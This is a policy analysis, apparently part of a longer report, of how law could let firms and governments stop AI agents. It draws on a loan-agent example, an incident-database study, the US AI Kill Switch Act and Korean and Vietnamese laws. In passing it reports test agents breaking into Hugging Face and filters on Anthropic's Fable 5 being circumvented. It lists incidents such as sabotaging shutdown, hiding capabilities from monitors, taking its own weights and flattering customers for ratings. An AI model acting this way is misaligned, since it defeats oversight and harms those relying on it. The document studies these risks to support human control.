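Hacker and colleagues count interactions among agents as a risk that both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlook. They argue this largely by analogy with finance, where trouble spreads from one institution to the next. More direct evidence came a month after their paper appeared in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents pooled their findings in the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents were all part of one company's tests, so the episode is weak evidence about agents from different firms.

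Interaction can also make a safeguard weaker than it looks. Suppose the scoring agent gets 200 of the day's 10,000 applications wrong, and a checking agent catches nine mistakes in ten. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the scorer's, 20 bad decisions get through. If both agents run on the same model and the checker cannot detect half of the scorer's mistakes, it misses those 100 and a further 10, so 110 get through. Testing each agent separately might not reveal the errors they share.

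Hacker and Holweg raise the main objection themselves. They hold that agents generally pose substantially the same risks as other AI systems, although greater autonomy calls for stronger proof that an agent can be trusted. The strongest counterargument they give to special rules for widely used agents is that the core of the risk usually comes from the underlying model. The companies behind the most advanced models already have to foresee and reduce systemic risks, so rules for agents would duplicate that work.

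They also give reasons to doubt this. The software around a model determines which tools it can use, what it remembers and how much it may do unsupervised, and this can create risks that the model alone does not. A builder could also assemble a powerful agent from small models. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training calculations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, so an agent built entirely from models below that threshold could fall outside the rules for general-purpose models.

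A model company also cannot deal with every risk at the source because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it usually cannot see harm in a particular setting. The loan team's model company could not be expected to know that one bank's reading agent confuses monthly and annual income. It could be expected to know that its model is good at finding security holes, so regulating agents for that danger as well might be redundant.

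### What assessment before release can miss

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided between clearly defined roles. Agents that act and adapt on their own put all three assumptions under strain.

Their best example is the sequel to Anthropic's vending machine experiment, run months after the first with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The machine did much better than before in Anthropic's own offices. When the same system was installed at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate assessment of the system in Anthropic's offices would have been badly wrong about how it performed at the *Journal*.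 This is only one experiment, but the setting changes in the same way when a vendor sells one agent to several banks.

Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. If the loan team makes a mistake in one application in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 applications has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. In ordinary use, the mistake would occur about once a day. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, and the 1,200 agents in the July attack formed more than 700,000.

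However, the law relies only partly on assessment before release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* ends its list of compliance steps with continuous risk management after release, including checks for drift, or gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. Model companies that sign the Code of Practice must consider the foreseeable ways other firms could build their models into agents. An appendix to the code lists collusion with other models among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, so a company can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen agents working together.

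Some of the follow-up requirements are still weak. Banks that use AI for credit scoring must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start and update the assessment when circumstances change. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assessment is one-off or periodic, while an agent may regularly change its behaviour in ways that call for a new one. They also note that the deployer's duty to monitor depends largely on the provider's instructions, so sparse instructions can leave the bank with little to monitor.

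If assessment can't foresee every harm, the case is stronger for some stops than for others. A circuit breaker trips only on a signal somebody thought to measure, so it may miss an unforeseen harm. A kill switch works whatever the cause, provided that a person recognises the harm. Limits on what the agent can do, such as a cap on total payments, also work without anyone knowing the cause. The more the argument relies on unforeseen harms, the more it favours these general limits over alarms tuned to particular faults.

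### How quickly a person can step in

Hacker and Holweg note that an agent may decide quickly and across many tasks at once, which could make real-time human monitoring infeasible. They distinguish a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from one "on the loop", who supervises the operation as a whole. At seven applications a minute, the loan agent works too fast for a person in the loop. In the draft, Hacker and colleagues describe a similar problem with cyber incidents, which can unfold in minutes or hours, too fast for crisis procedures designed around slower events.

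Even so, Hacker and Holweg's remedy depends on people. They expect semi-automated monitoring to be needed, but their proposed protocol relies on scheduled reviews, so its usefulness depends on how often those happen. With daily reviews, the bank could pay out €25 million to 5,000 borrowers before anyone looked. Hourly reviews would reduce that to about €1 million and 200 borrowers.

More frequent reviews leave less time for each one. A clerk who spent three minutes on each application and did nothing else could check 20 an hour. If a fault spoiled one decision in 20, the clerk would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad decision in the first hour. If it spoiled one in 200, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Scheduled reviews can therefore catch large, persistent faults within a few hours, but they are a poor defence against small faults or a fraudster who needs only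 20 minutes.

The claim that people are too slow also doesn't hold for every agent. A recruiter can keep up with an agent that shortlists 40 job applicants a week, and can reverse a bad decision before anyone has been rejected. Requiring automatic stops in all high-risk systems would burden such an employer for little benefit, and most of the alarms might be false. Speed justifies requiring them only where an agent acts faster than people can check it and its actions are hard to undo.

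### When a report comes too late

Monitoring can prevent further harm only once someone has noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted. Suppose fraudsters are obtaining €100,000 an hour from the loan agent. If monitoring raises the alarm after one hour and staff take two more to agree on a response, the bank loses €300,000 even though the monitoring worked. Automatically holding payments when the alarm was raised would have saved €200,000 of that.

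Monitoring without a built-in stop can still prevent some harm. In the same example, a fraud that would otherwise have lasted all weekend ended after three hours. This benefit and the AI Act's duty to suspend a harmful agent both depend on the bank being able to act quickly. Hacker and Holweg's protocol would make the bank more likely to notice the harm in time, but it would be of little use if the bank needed two days to find out which keys to revoke.

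Hacker and Holweg object on practical grounds to relying on ever more detailed monitoring. Recording every step of an autonomous agent's decisions may be technically difficult, and the records would need enormous amounts of storage and energy. This favours simple stops. The bank needs very little data to know how much money has left in the past hour, but far more to explain why the agent approved each loan.

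Public authorities would be slower than the bank. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office may delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee agents. They treat this as a reason to give regulators better tools, but it could equally be a reason to make firms install stops that work without a regulator, since an authority short of experts would have trouble deciding within an hour whether a particular agent should keep running.

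### Which agents a new duty would add

The AI Act already requires a means of stopping high-risk systems, so a new duty would matter most for the agents the Act leaves out. Hacker and Holweg describe a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. Its mistakes could affect millions of people, but it fits none of the Act's high-risk categories, so Article 14 would not require its provider to build a stop button.

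The scholars consider a new legal category for widely used general-purpose agents, modelled on the rules for general-purpose models. Whoever combined a model with tools and memory to make such an agent would become its provider, with duties to find and reduce its risks. This could be more efficient, because the provider could deal with a risk once and spare every customer the same work. The scholars conclude that the idea is still "more theoretical than empirically grounded", but add that the case for it may become stronger as agents combine several models and gain more direct access to real-world tools.

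For now, they propose addressing agents explicitly in the Commission's guidelines and the EU's technical standards, then returning to the question when the AI Act comes up for review. This could settle details for high-risk agents such as the bank's, but a standard can't extend a legal requirement to a product the law leaves out, such as the coding agent. Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned that industry's large part in writing standards, and the wide discretion the Act leaves providers, could weaken the constraints on agents.

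Hacker and Holweg also point to related laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which can include agents sold as software. The NIS 2 Directive requires essential services to manage and report cyber incidents. People harmed by a defective product can also sue. These laws address much of the risk from the coding agent, because its main danger is a security failure. They do little about an agent that is secure but makes bad decisions, and compensation comes only after the damage.

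The remaining objection is cost. Hacker and Holweg warn that another layer of duties would fall heavily on the many small firms that build agents on models bought from others. The Commission has been trying to simplify the AI Act since 2025, and the Omnibus has already postponed the Act's main duties. Hacker also co-wrote a 2025 study with Kilian and Costas on proposals to simplify European AI regulation. He and Holweg think a new category for agents is unlikely to be politically feasible at present, but that this does not count against the idea on its merits.

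The cost of a stop mechanism would depend on what the law required. A firm that already issues its agent's keys could probably arrange to revoke them all at once at little expense. Regular drills and weekend on-call staff would cost a small company far more. A modest duty for agents outside the high-risk list might therefore require a tested way of revoking the agent's permissions and a named person authorised to use it, with automatic limits only for agents that can do irreversible damage quickly. Such a duty would go further than Hacker and Holweg recommend, but it would address the gap they identified and follow their preference for amending existing law over writing a new one.

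### Agents that belong to different firms

Suppose a borrower's agent asks a broker's agent to find a loan, and the broker's agent applies to five banks, whose agents each reply with an offer. Seven agents are working together, but no firm directs all of them. Hacker and Holweg's proposed category would not solve this, because it treats whoever assembled a general-purpose agent as its provider, and nobody assembled this group. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that duties to pass on information do not fix such fragmented responsibility.

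The law could instead require each firm to be able to disconnect its own agent and refuse requests from other firms' agents. EU trading rules already take this approach by requiring exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders. If the broker's agent began sending thousands of duplicate applications, each bank could block it without anyone's permission. But each firm would see only its own part of the traffic, so five banks might each consider the broker's requests normal even if the total was abnormal.

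Hacker and Holweg present their contract law proposals as a way to make trade between agents easier, but the proposals are also relevant to this problem. Under a "traffic light" scheme, a firm would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent and publish it in a form that people and other software can read. They illustrate this with a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. If the airline had published a grade, customers could have seen that the chatbot was allowed to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant special terms, and a promise of a discount would have had no legal effect. The borrower's agent could check the bank's grade in the same way and reject an offer that exceeded it.

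The scheme would also settle some questions about which agreements still bind a firm after a halt. A firm would normally be bound by what its agent agreed, and a private instruction to the agent would not count against a customer who had no reason to know of it. If the bank shut down its loan agent while 17 honest borrowers held approval letters, it would probably have to honour the letters. A fraudster who had tricked the agent into approving a loan could not rely on the letter in the same way, because Hacker and Holweg make an exception for bad faith.

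They would also bar agents from certain transactions or require extra safeguards for them. Their examples include selling a company's core assets and making commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. This would protect a firm from one catastrophic mistake but not from many small ones. The loan agent lends only €5,000 at a time, so no loan would come near the limit, however many bad ones it made.

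## Proposals that let a government order a shutdown

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to intervene in what agents do, but they do not measure how much harm continues because nobody can intervene. Perez tried to measure this using a catalogue of AI incidents. He concludes that for most kinds of harm, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. If he is right, what is missing is the stop order, a binding instruction from a public authority to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. Few laws provide for one.

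### What stopped harmful systems, and what could have

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms run by a non-profit group. Its May 2026 edition listed 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports, then judged whether AI was central to the harm and what, if anything, stopped the system. If nothing did, they judged whether something could have and what was missing. Perez fixed his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole set, and he decided many of the hardest cases himself.

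The question about AI's role removed 187 incidents, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these (about 80 per cent), nothing stopped the system. A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop.

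Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Firms stopped their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist output. Government agencies made 58 stops, courts made 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 came from technical cut-offs built into the system, which are closest to the popular idea of a kill switch.

Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system and did not. In 506, legal or institutional authority was missing, and in the other 126, someone would have had to build the necessary technology.

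The balance between missing authority and missing technology changes with the kind of system and harm:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Systems that only return an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |
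| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For autonomous systems, the gap was nearly always technical. However, 15 of those 30 technical gaps involve vehicles, eight involve robots and only six involve software agents, so there is very little evidence about systems like the loan agent. The bank in our example can already revoke keys and freeze payments, so it may be more like the firms in the first row of the table. Autonomous systems were also stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems that only return an output. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

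### How far to trust the 80 per cent figures

The finding that harmful systems usually keep running holds up well within the database. Perez checked the 677 incidents on which both models agreed throughout and found no stop in 83 per cent. But the database includes only reported incidents. If a bank halts a faulty loan agent before it harms anyone, the episode will probably never appear. The true share of faults that someone stops is therefore likely to be higher than 20 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

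The finding about missing authority is less certain. The coding rules always count harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because Perez thinks the main thing lacking is a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone else might call the gap technical, since no filter can reliably catch such content before it spreads. Moving all 249 cases to the technical category would cut the legal share from 80 per cent to 41 per cent. Perez tests a narrower change, to the 78 cases where he used the rule to settle a disagreement between the models, and the legal share falls to 68 per cent.

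Many of these cases are also weak support for a shutdown power. For example, a person whose face appears in a fake video needs a way to have the video removed, and shutting down the program that made it would not do that.

It is also hard to distinguish authority that nobody has from authority that nobody uses. Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts kept using it after journalists documented racial disparities in its scores, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing, with warnings. It seems at least as natural to say that a court with the power to stop the program declined to. The two models disagreed about this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, which works against his thesis.

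The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing mostly hard ones, and changed the answer in five.

The study still supports a modest case for stop orders. A public authority with the power to order a halt might have made a difference where a firm could have stopped its system but did not, or where no one could compel it to. The authority would have had to learn of the harm in time, and the study does not examine whether it would have.

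### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. They are the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean statutes, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act.

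Seven of the survey's forty entries contain a binding stop. That proportion makes the gap look somewhat worse than it is, because the survey counts thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots separately. If it counted them as one, it would have 28 entries, and a quarter of them would contain a binding stop. Some of the other entries, such as the OECD's AI principles, were never meant to be binding.

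Of the seven measures, only the EU AI Act, the older of the two Korean statutes and the Vietnamese law can be used to stop an AI system while it is running. The others restrict a service or its use. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can order a service to stop if its provider refuses to correct a breach.

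No legal instrument in force covers the processors, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program. The EU's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn is the only binding rule that applies to the model itself.

Two other American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but give no one the power to act on the reports. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the authority should do next, or ensures that it has the expertise or legal power to intervene.

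### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to a government kill switch. Under Article 60, which dates from 2020, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to whoever develops, provides or uses the technology, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency can make the request even if the firm has not reported or admitted a problem.

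The rest of the article lets the science minister publish minimum safety measures, including ones for emergency shutdown, but only recommend that firms adopt them. A firm could therefore receive a binding request to use a shutdown function that it was never required to build. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no particular agency is responsible for it. The power would not help an applicant whom a loan agent had refused because of her ethnic origin, since she faces no threat to life or body.

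Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, works more like ordinary regulation. If an investigation finds that a firm has breached the Act, the minister can order it to stop or correct the breach, and a firm that ignores the order can be fined. A provider of a high-impact system without arrangements for human oversight could have to stop offering it until those arrangements are in place. The Act does not require such systems to have a shutdown function, but it allows public funding for research into how to implement the older statute's emergency shutdown.

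Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, whether or not the firm has failed to act. Perez thinks the law assigns responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law he surveyed.

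The Vietnamese law gives systems that were already running a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance, so an older loan agent would have until about September 2027. During that period the authority can still ask for a system to be suspended or terminated if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm. This transitional power is in one respect stronger than the permanent one, which requires an incident.

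### The American AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a running AI system restricted or shut down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The details below come from the sponsor's text of 13 July. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

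The bill applies to a firm that meets three tests. It must operate an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer that technology to others, for example as an online service. And the firm and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Firms that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

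Covered firms would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output.
- Terminate users' access.
- Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the firm or the Secretary identifies as risky.
- Shut the technology down.

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to make these requirements binding by rule, and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Firms might therefore have to build the capability three months before the standards are published. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as throttling, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup system, and the risk that a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure.

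The ability to suspend one pattern of use would be the most useful for the loan agent. The model company probably meets all three tests, but the software vendor would meet them only if it earned $500 million from the technology. The bank probably falls outside because it uses the agent only for its own lending. The Secretary could order the model company to refuse this agent's requests while still serving its other customers. But the order would not stop loans already in the bank's payment queue, so more loans would go out than with a halt at the bank, as in the earlier example.

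### When the Secretary could act

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
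- Concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Perez objects that the order reacts to a completed incident and cannot be used against imminent harm. This is true of ordinary faults. To cause $100 million in damage through €5,000 loans, the loan agent would have to approve around 20,000 fraudulent ones, or every loan it makes in four days. But the other three kinds of incident do not require anyone to have been hurt, so an agent that hid its activity from its monitors could face an order before it had done any damage.

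The loss-of-control test may be too easy to meet. The bill gives examples, such as a system altering its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own model weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, but the definition is not limited to them. Under a literal reading, an AI sales assistant that began flattering customers to raise its ratings might be pursuing an unintended goal. A shutdown would be unlikely because the Secretary's response must be proportionate, but the firm would still have to report the incident within 15 days. A cautious firm might submit hundreds of such reports.

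Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The last criticism fits this bill best. The bill names the official and lists the actions, but its loss-of-control test leaves that official to decide how serious an unintended goal has to be.

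The bill might also not have covered the attack that gave it publicity. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

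The bill defines red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached the open internet has left that environment. The definition of covered technology also depends on the cost of computing, not on whether the model has been released, so OpenAI's other products could bring the whole company under the bill. These are reasonable readings, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a firm facing a stop order would certainly argue that the phrase covered an escaped test. One more sentence in the bill could settle whether it does.

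### Deadlines and penalties under the bill

A firm that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell operators and users how the order affected them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried the order out. The Secretary would then have to verify this, for instance by an audit or an inspection. The firm could challenge the order, which would stay in force in the meantime:

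| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The firm may ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The firm may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it |

A firm could therefore spend a week offline before it learned whether the Secretary had changed her mind. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for resuming service. Even if a firm fixed the fault in three days, the bill would not require the Secretary to let it restart.

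Penalties reach $2 million a day for most breaches and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a firm with $500 million in annual covered revenue would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. The fine would be less of a burden for the largest developers, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

One clause could undermine these penalties. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the firm corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a late report or a faulty form, but read literally, the clause would also protect a firm whose shutdown mechanism failed when the Secretary ordered its use, which is when the law matters most. A loan agent left running for those 30 days would handle 300,000 applications. An exception for emergency orders would remove the protection in such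 cases.

Supporters think the law would have value even if no Secretary ever used it. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter argues that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter there predicts that developers able to monitor and stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. This may prove right for banks and hospitals, which have their own reasons to want a reliable way to stop an agent, but if it were wholly right, the law would be less necessary.

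### Proposals that keep the switch with the firm, and a British refusal

The AI Emergency Button Act, another American proposal, would leave firms in control of shutdowns. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, took the same approach in more detail. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every version of it under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. Developers would have had to specify the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

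SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their systems, but no official could have ordered a shutdown. Firms already make more stops than anyone else, and the incident study suggests that this duty would help a firm that wants to stop a system but lacks the means. It would probably not help in cases like the 340 where somebody had the means and did not use them, or where a firm prefers to keep running a system that earns it money but harms other people.

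SB 1047 also covered only what the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a loan agent that another company built on a downloaded copy of the model.

California's legislature has considered a narrower rule that would have removed some of the discretion. The PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have required a circuit breaker in companion chatbots. If a user twice expressed a credible crisis, such as thoughts of suicide, within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed what the user had written. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator or acted as its agent, so the decision to resume would have stayed with the firm.

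Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. The government has since rejected a House of Lords amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have given it a shutdown power. In an emergency, ministers would probably have to rely on powers written for other purposes, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

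### Perez's plan

Perez proposes a system that would bind more firms than the AI Kill Switch Act. Each party that controls a point where an agent can be stopped would have to maintain the ability to stop it there and do so when ordered. For the loan agent, those parties are the model company, the vendor, the bank and the cloud host. Firms would carry out the regulator's orders themselves, so no official would need a connection to the agent.

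Those duties would cover ordinary operation. For emergencies, Perez would let the agency that oversees a system give orders directly to the infrastructure firms beneath it, including computing providers, services that host models and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could act only where necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users;
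- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
- state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met.

Affected firms could obtain prompt review. These limits address several gaps in the American bill, under which an order has no expiry date and the firm does not know what it must do to restart.

The order to infrastructure firms would be most useful when the firm running the agent is unreachable or uncooperative. It would let a European supervisor make a foreign vendor's cloud host turn off the server, which the AI Act does not clearly allow. But a host knows little about lending, so the order would have to identify the right customer account or server. A mistake could take an unrelated business offline.

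He does not want to rely on goodwill, and the effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, shows why. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily. A participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because they would have quit. The group did cooperate, so the case is evidence both that voluntary action can happen and that it is fragile. A loan agent's model company, vendor and host might cooperate less readily if one of them stood to lose its main customer.

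Perez bases the duty to maintain stopping capacity on his finding that physical and autonomous systems usually lacked the technical means to stop. His evidence only loosely supports the proposal. One case the study counts as a technical gap is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky and drove under it, killing the driver. A duty to maintain an off switch at every site would not have helped the car recognise the danger in time, and neither would an order from an agency that learned of the crash afterwards. The duty makes more sense for software agents that act through keys and servers, but the study includes few of these.

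### Evidence for an order

Authorities need good information to decide whether to order a shutdown, and the developer usually has the most. Perez proposes three changes to the AI Act that would give more weight to what deployers know. Deployers could see the provider's records of how it tested the system. They would report a serious incident to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the bank must now tell the vendor first. If a deployer produced credible evidence that a stop might be justified, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a set period. The bank could then use evidence from its complaints desk to make the supervisor reach a decision, but could not dictate the outcome.

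He would also give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and the tests behind a developer's safety claims, to contest the findings and to get an answer from the authority. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading AI companies with an employee's access and a right to publish. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI followed. The evaluators' access would rest on a contract, which a company that disliked their findings could presumably decline to renew.

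Connecticut will try a more limited approach from 2027 to 2030, when the state can approve up to five organisations to verify whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the organisations cannot demand access from those that decline.

A second layer of the plan covers cases where a stop fails. Makers of physical equipment run by an agent would have to fit a manual control that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without the AI system. A bank could not find enough staff to process 10,000 loan applications a day, but it might keep enough to authorise payments and deal with urgent cases.

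### The proposals compared

The table sets the main measures against the four questions that Perez asks of any stopping rule.

| Measure | What can be stopped | Who may order it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large developers' systems, in whole or for one pattern of use | Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | The firm, which reports; the Secretary, who decides |
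| SB 1047 (California) | A model, its training and the versions its developer controls | The developer | Conditions the developer sets beforehand | The developer |
| Informatization Act (Korea) | A system or a service in operation | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency; the firm can plead good cause |
| Framework Act on AI (Korea) | Conduct that breaches the Act, which can include offering a system | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach found by an investigation | The ministry's investigators |
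| Law on AI (Vietnam) | A system, by suspension or recall | Provider or state agency | A serious incident; for older systems, a risk of serious harm | The reporting firms and the agency |
| Perez's plan | Specified activity, including at the servers and processors | The agency overseeing the system | Serious and imminent harm | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators |

No measure in force or before a legislature gives customers or the public a formal role in triggering a shutdown. The Korean agency could act on a tip from a member of the public but would not have to consider it. Perez's plan does more for banks and outside experts than for borrowers, who could complain to the supervisor, as they already can under the EU AI Act.

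The measures also balance speed and certainty differently. A Korean agency can act on its own judgement against a danger that has not yet caused harm. Korea's newer Act requires a proven breach, which protects firms but would make an order come too late for a fast-moving fault. The American bill falls in between, since its Secretary needs an incident but not necessarily an injury.

### Where the proposals stood at the end of 2026

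The Korean and Vietnamese laws are in force. SB 1047 and the PAUSE Act did not become law. Perez's plan, from a paper dated October 2026, is not before any legislature.

Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. If the bill does not pass by then, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

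Its chances may be better next year. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In January, Lieu becomes chair of the House Democrats' caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties in measures such as mandatory kill switches, but cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with Congress and the White House under different parties.

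Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would instead forbid new state requirements on how AI developers disclose risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text that would do so. The bill does not list shutdown duties among the banned requirements, so California could perhaps still pass a successor to SB 1047. But the ban on new state reporting requirements would make it harder for a state to know when a shutdown was needed.

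## Legal trade-offs: evidence, proportionality, review and liability

Congress is considering giving the Secretary of Homeland Security power to stop AI systems, but the Commerce Department has already stopped two. Its June 2026 ban on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone for at least two weeks. The department and Anthropic settled the matter by negotiation, not in court, and still disagree about the evidence.

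### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. The public got Fable 5, which has filters that block risky cybersecurity requests.

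Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable's filters and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, whom he told that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models worried him, not just Anthropic's. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of concern.

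The order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

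Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that the order cut off British users without warning. If our bank's loan agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped around midnight on a Friday, European time, leaving more than 20,000 applications waiting on Monday morning. The vendor might have set the agent to switch to an older Anthropic model, which the order did not affect, but the agent would then have made lending decisions with a model the bank might never have tested for lending.

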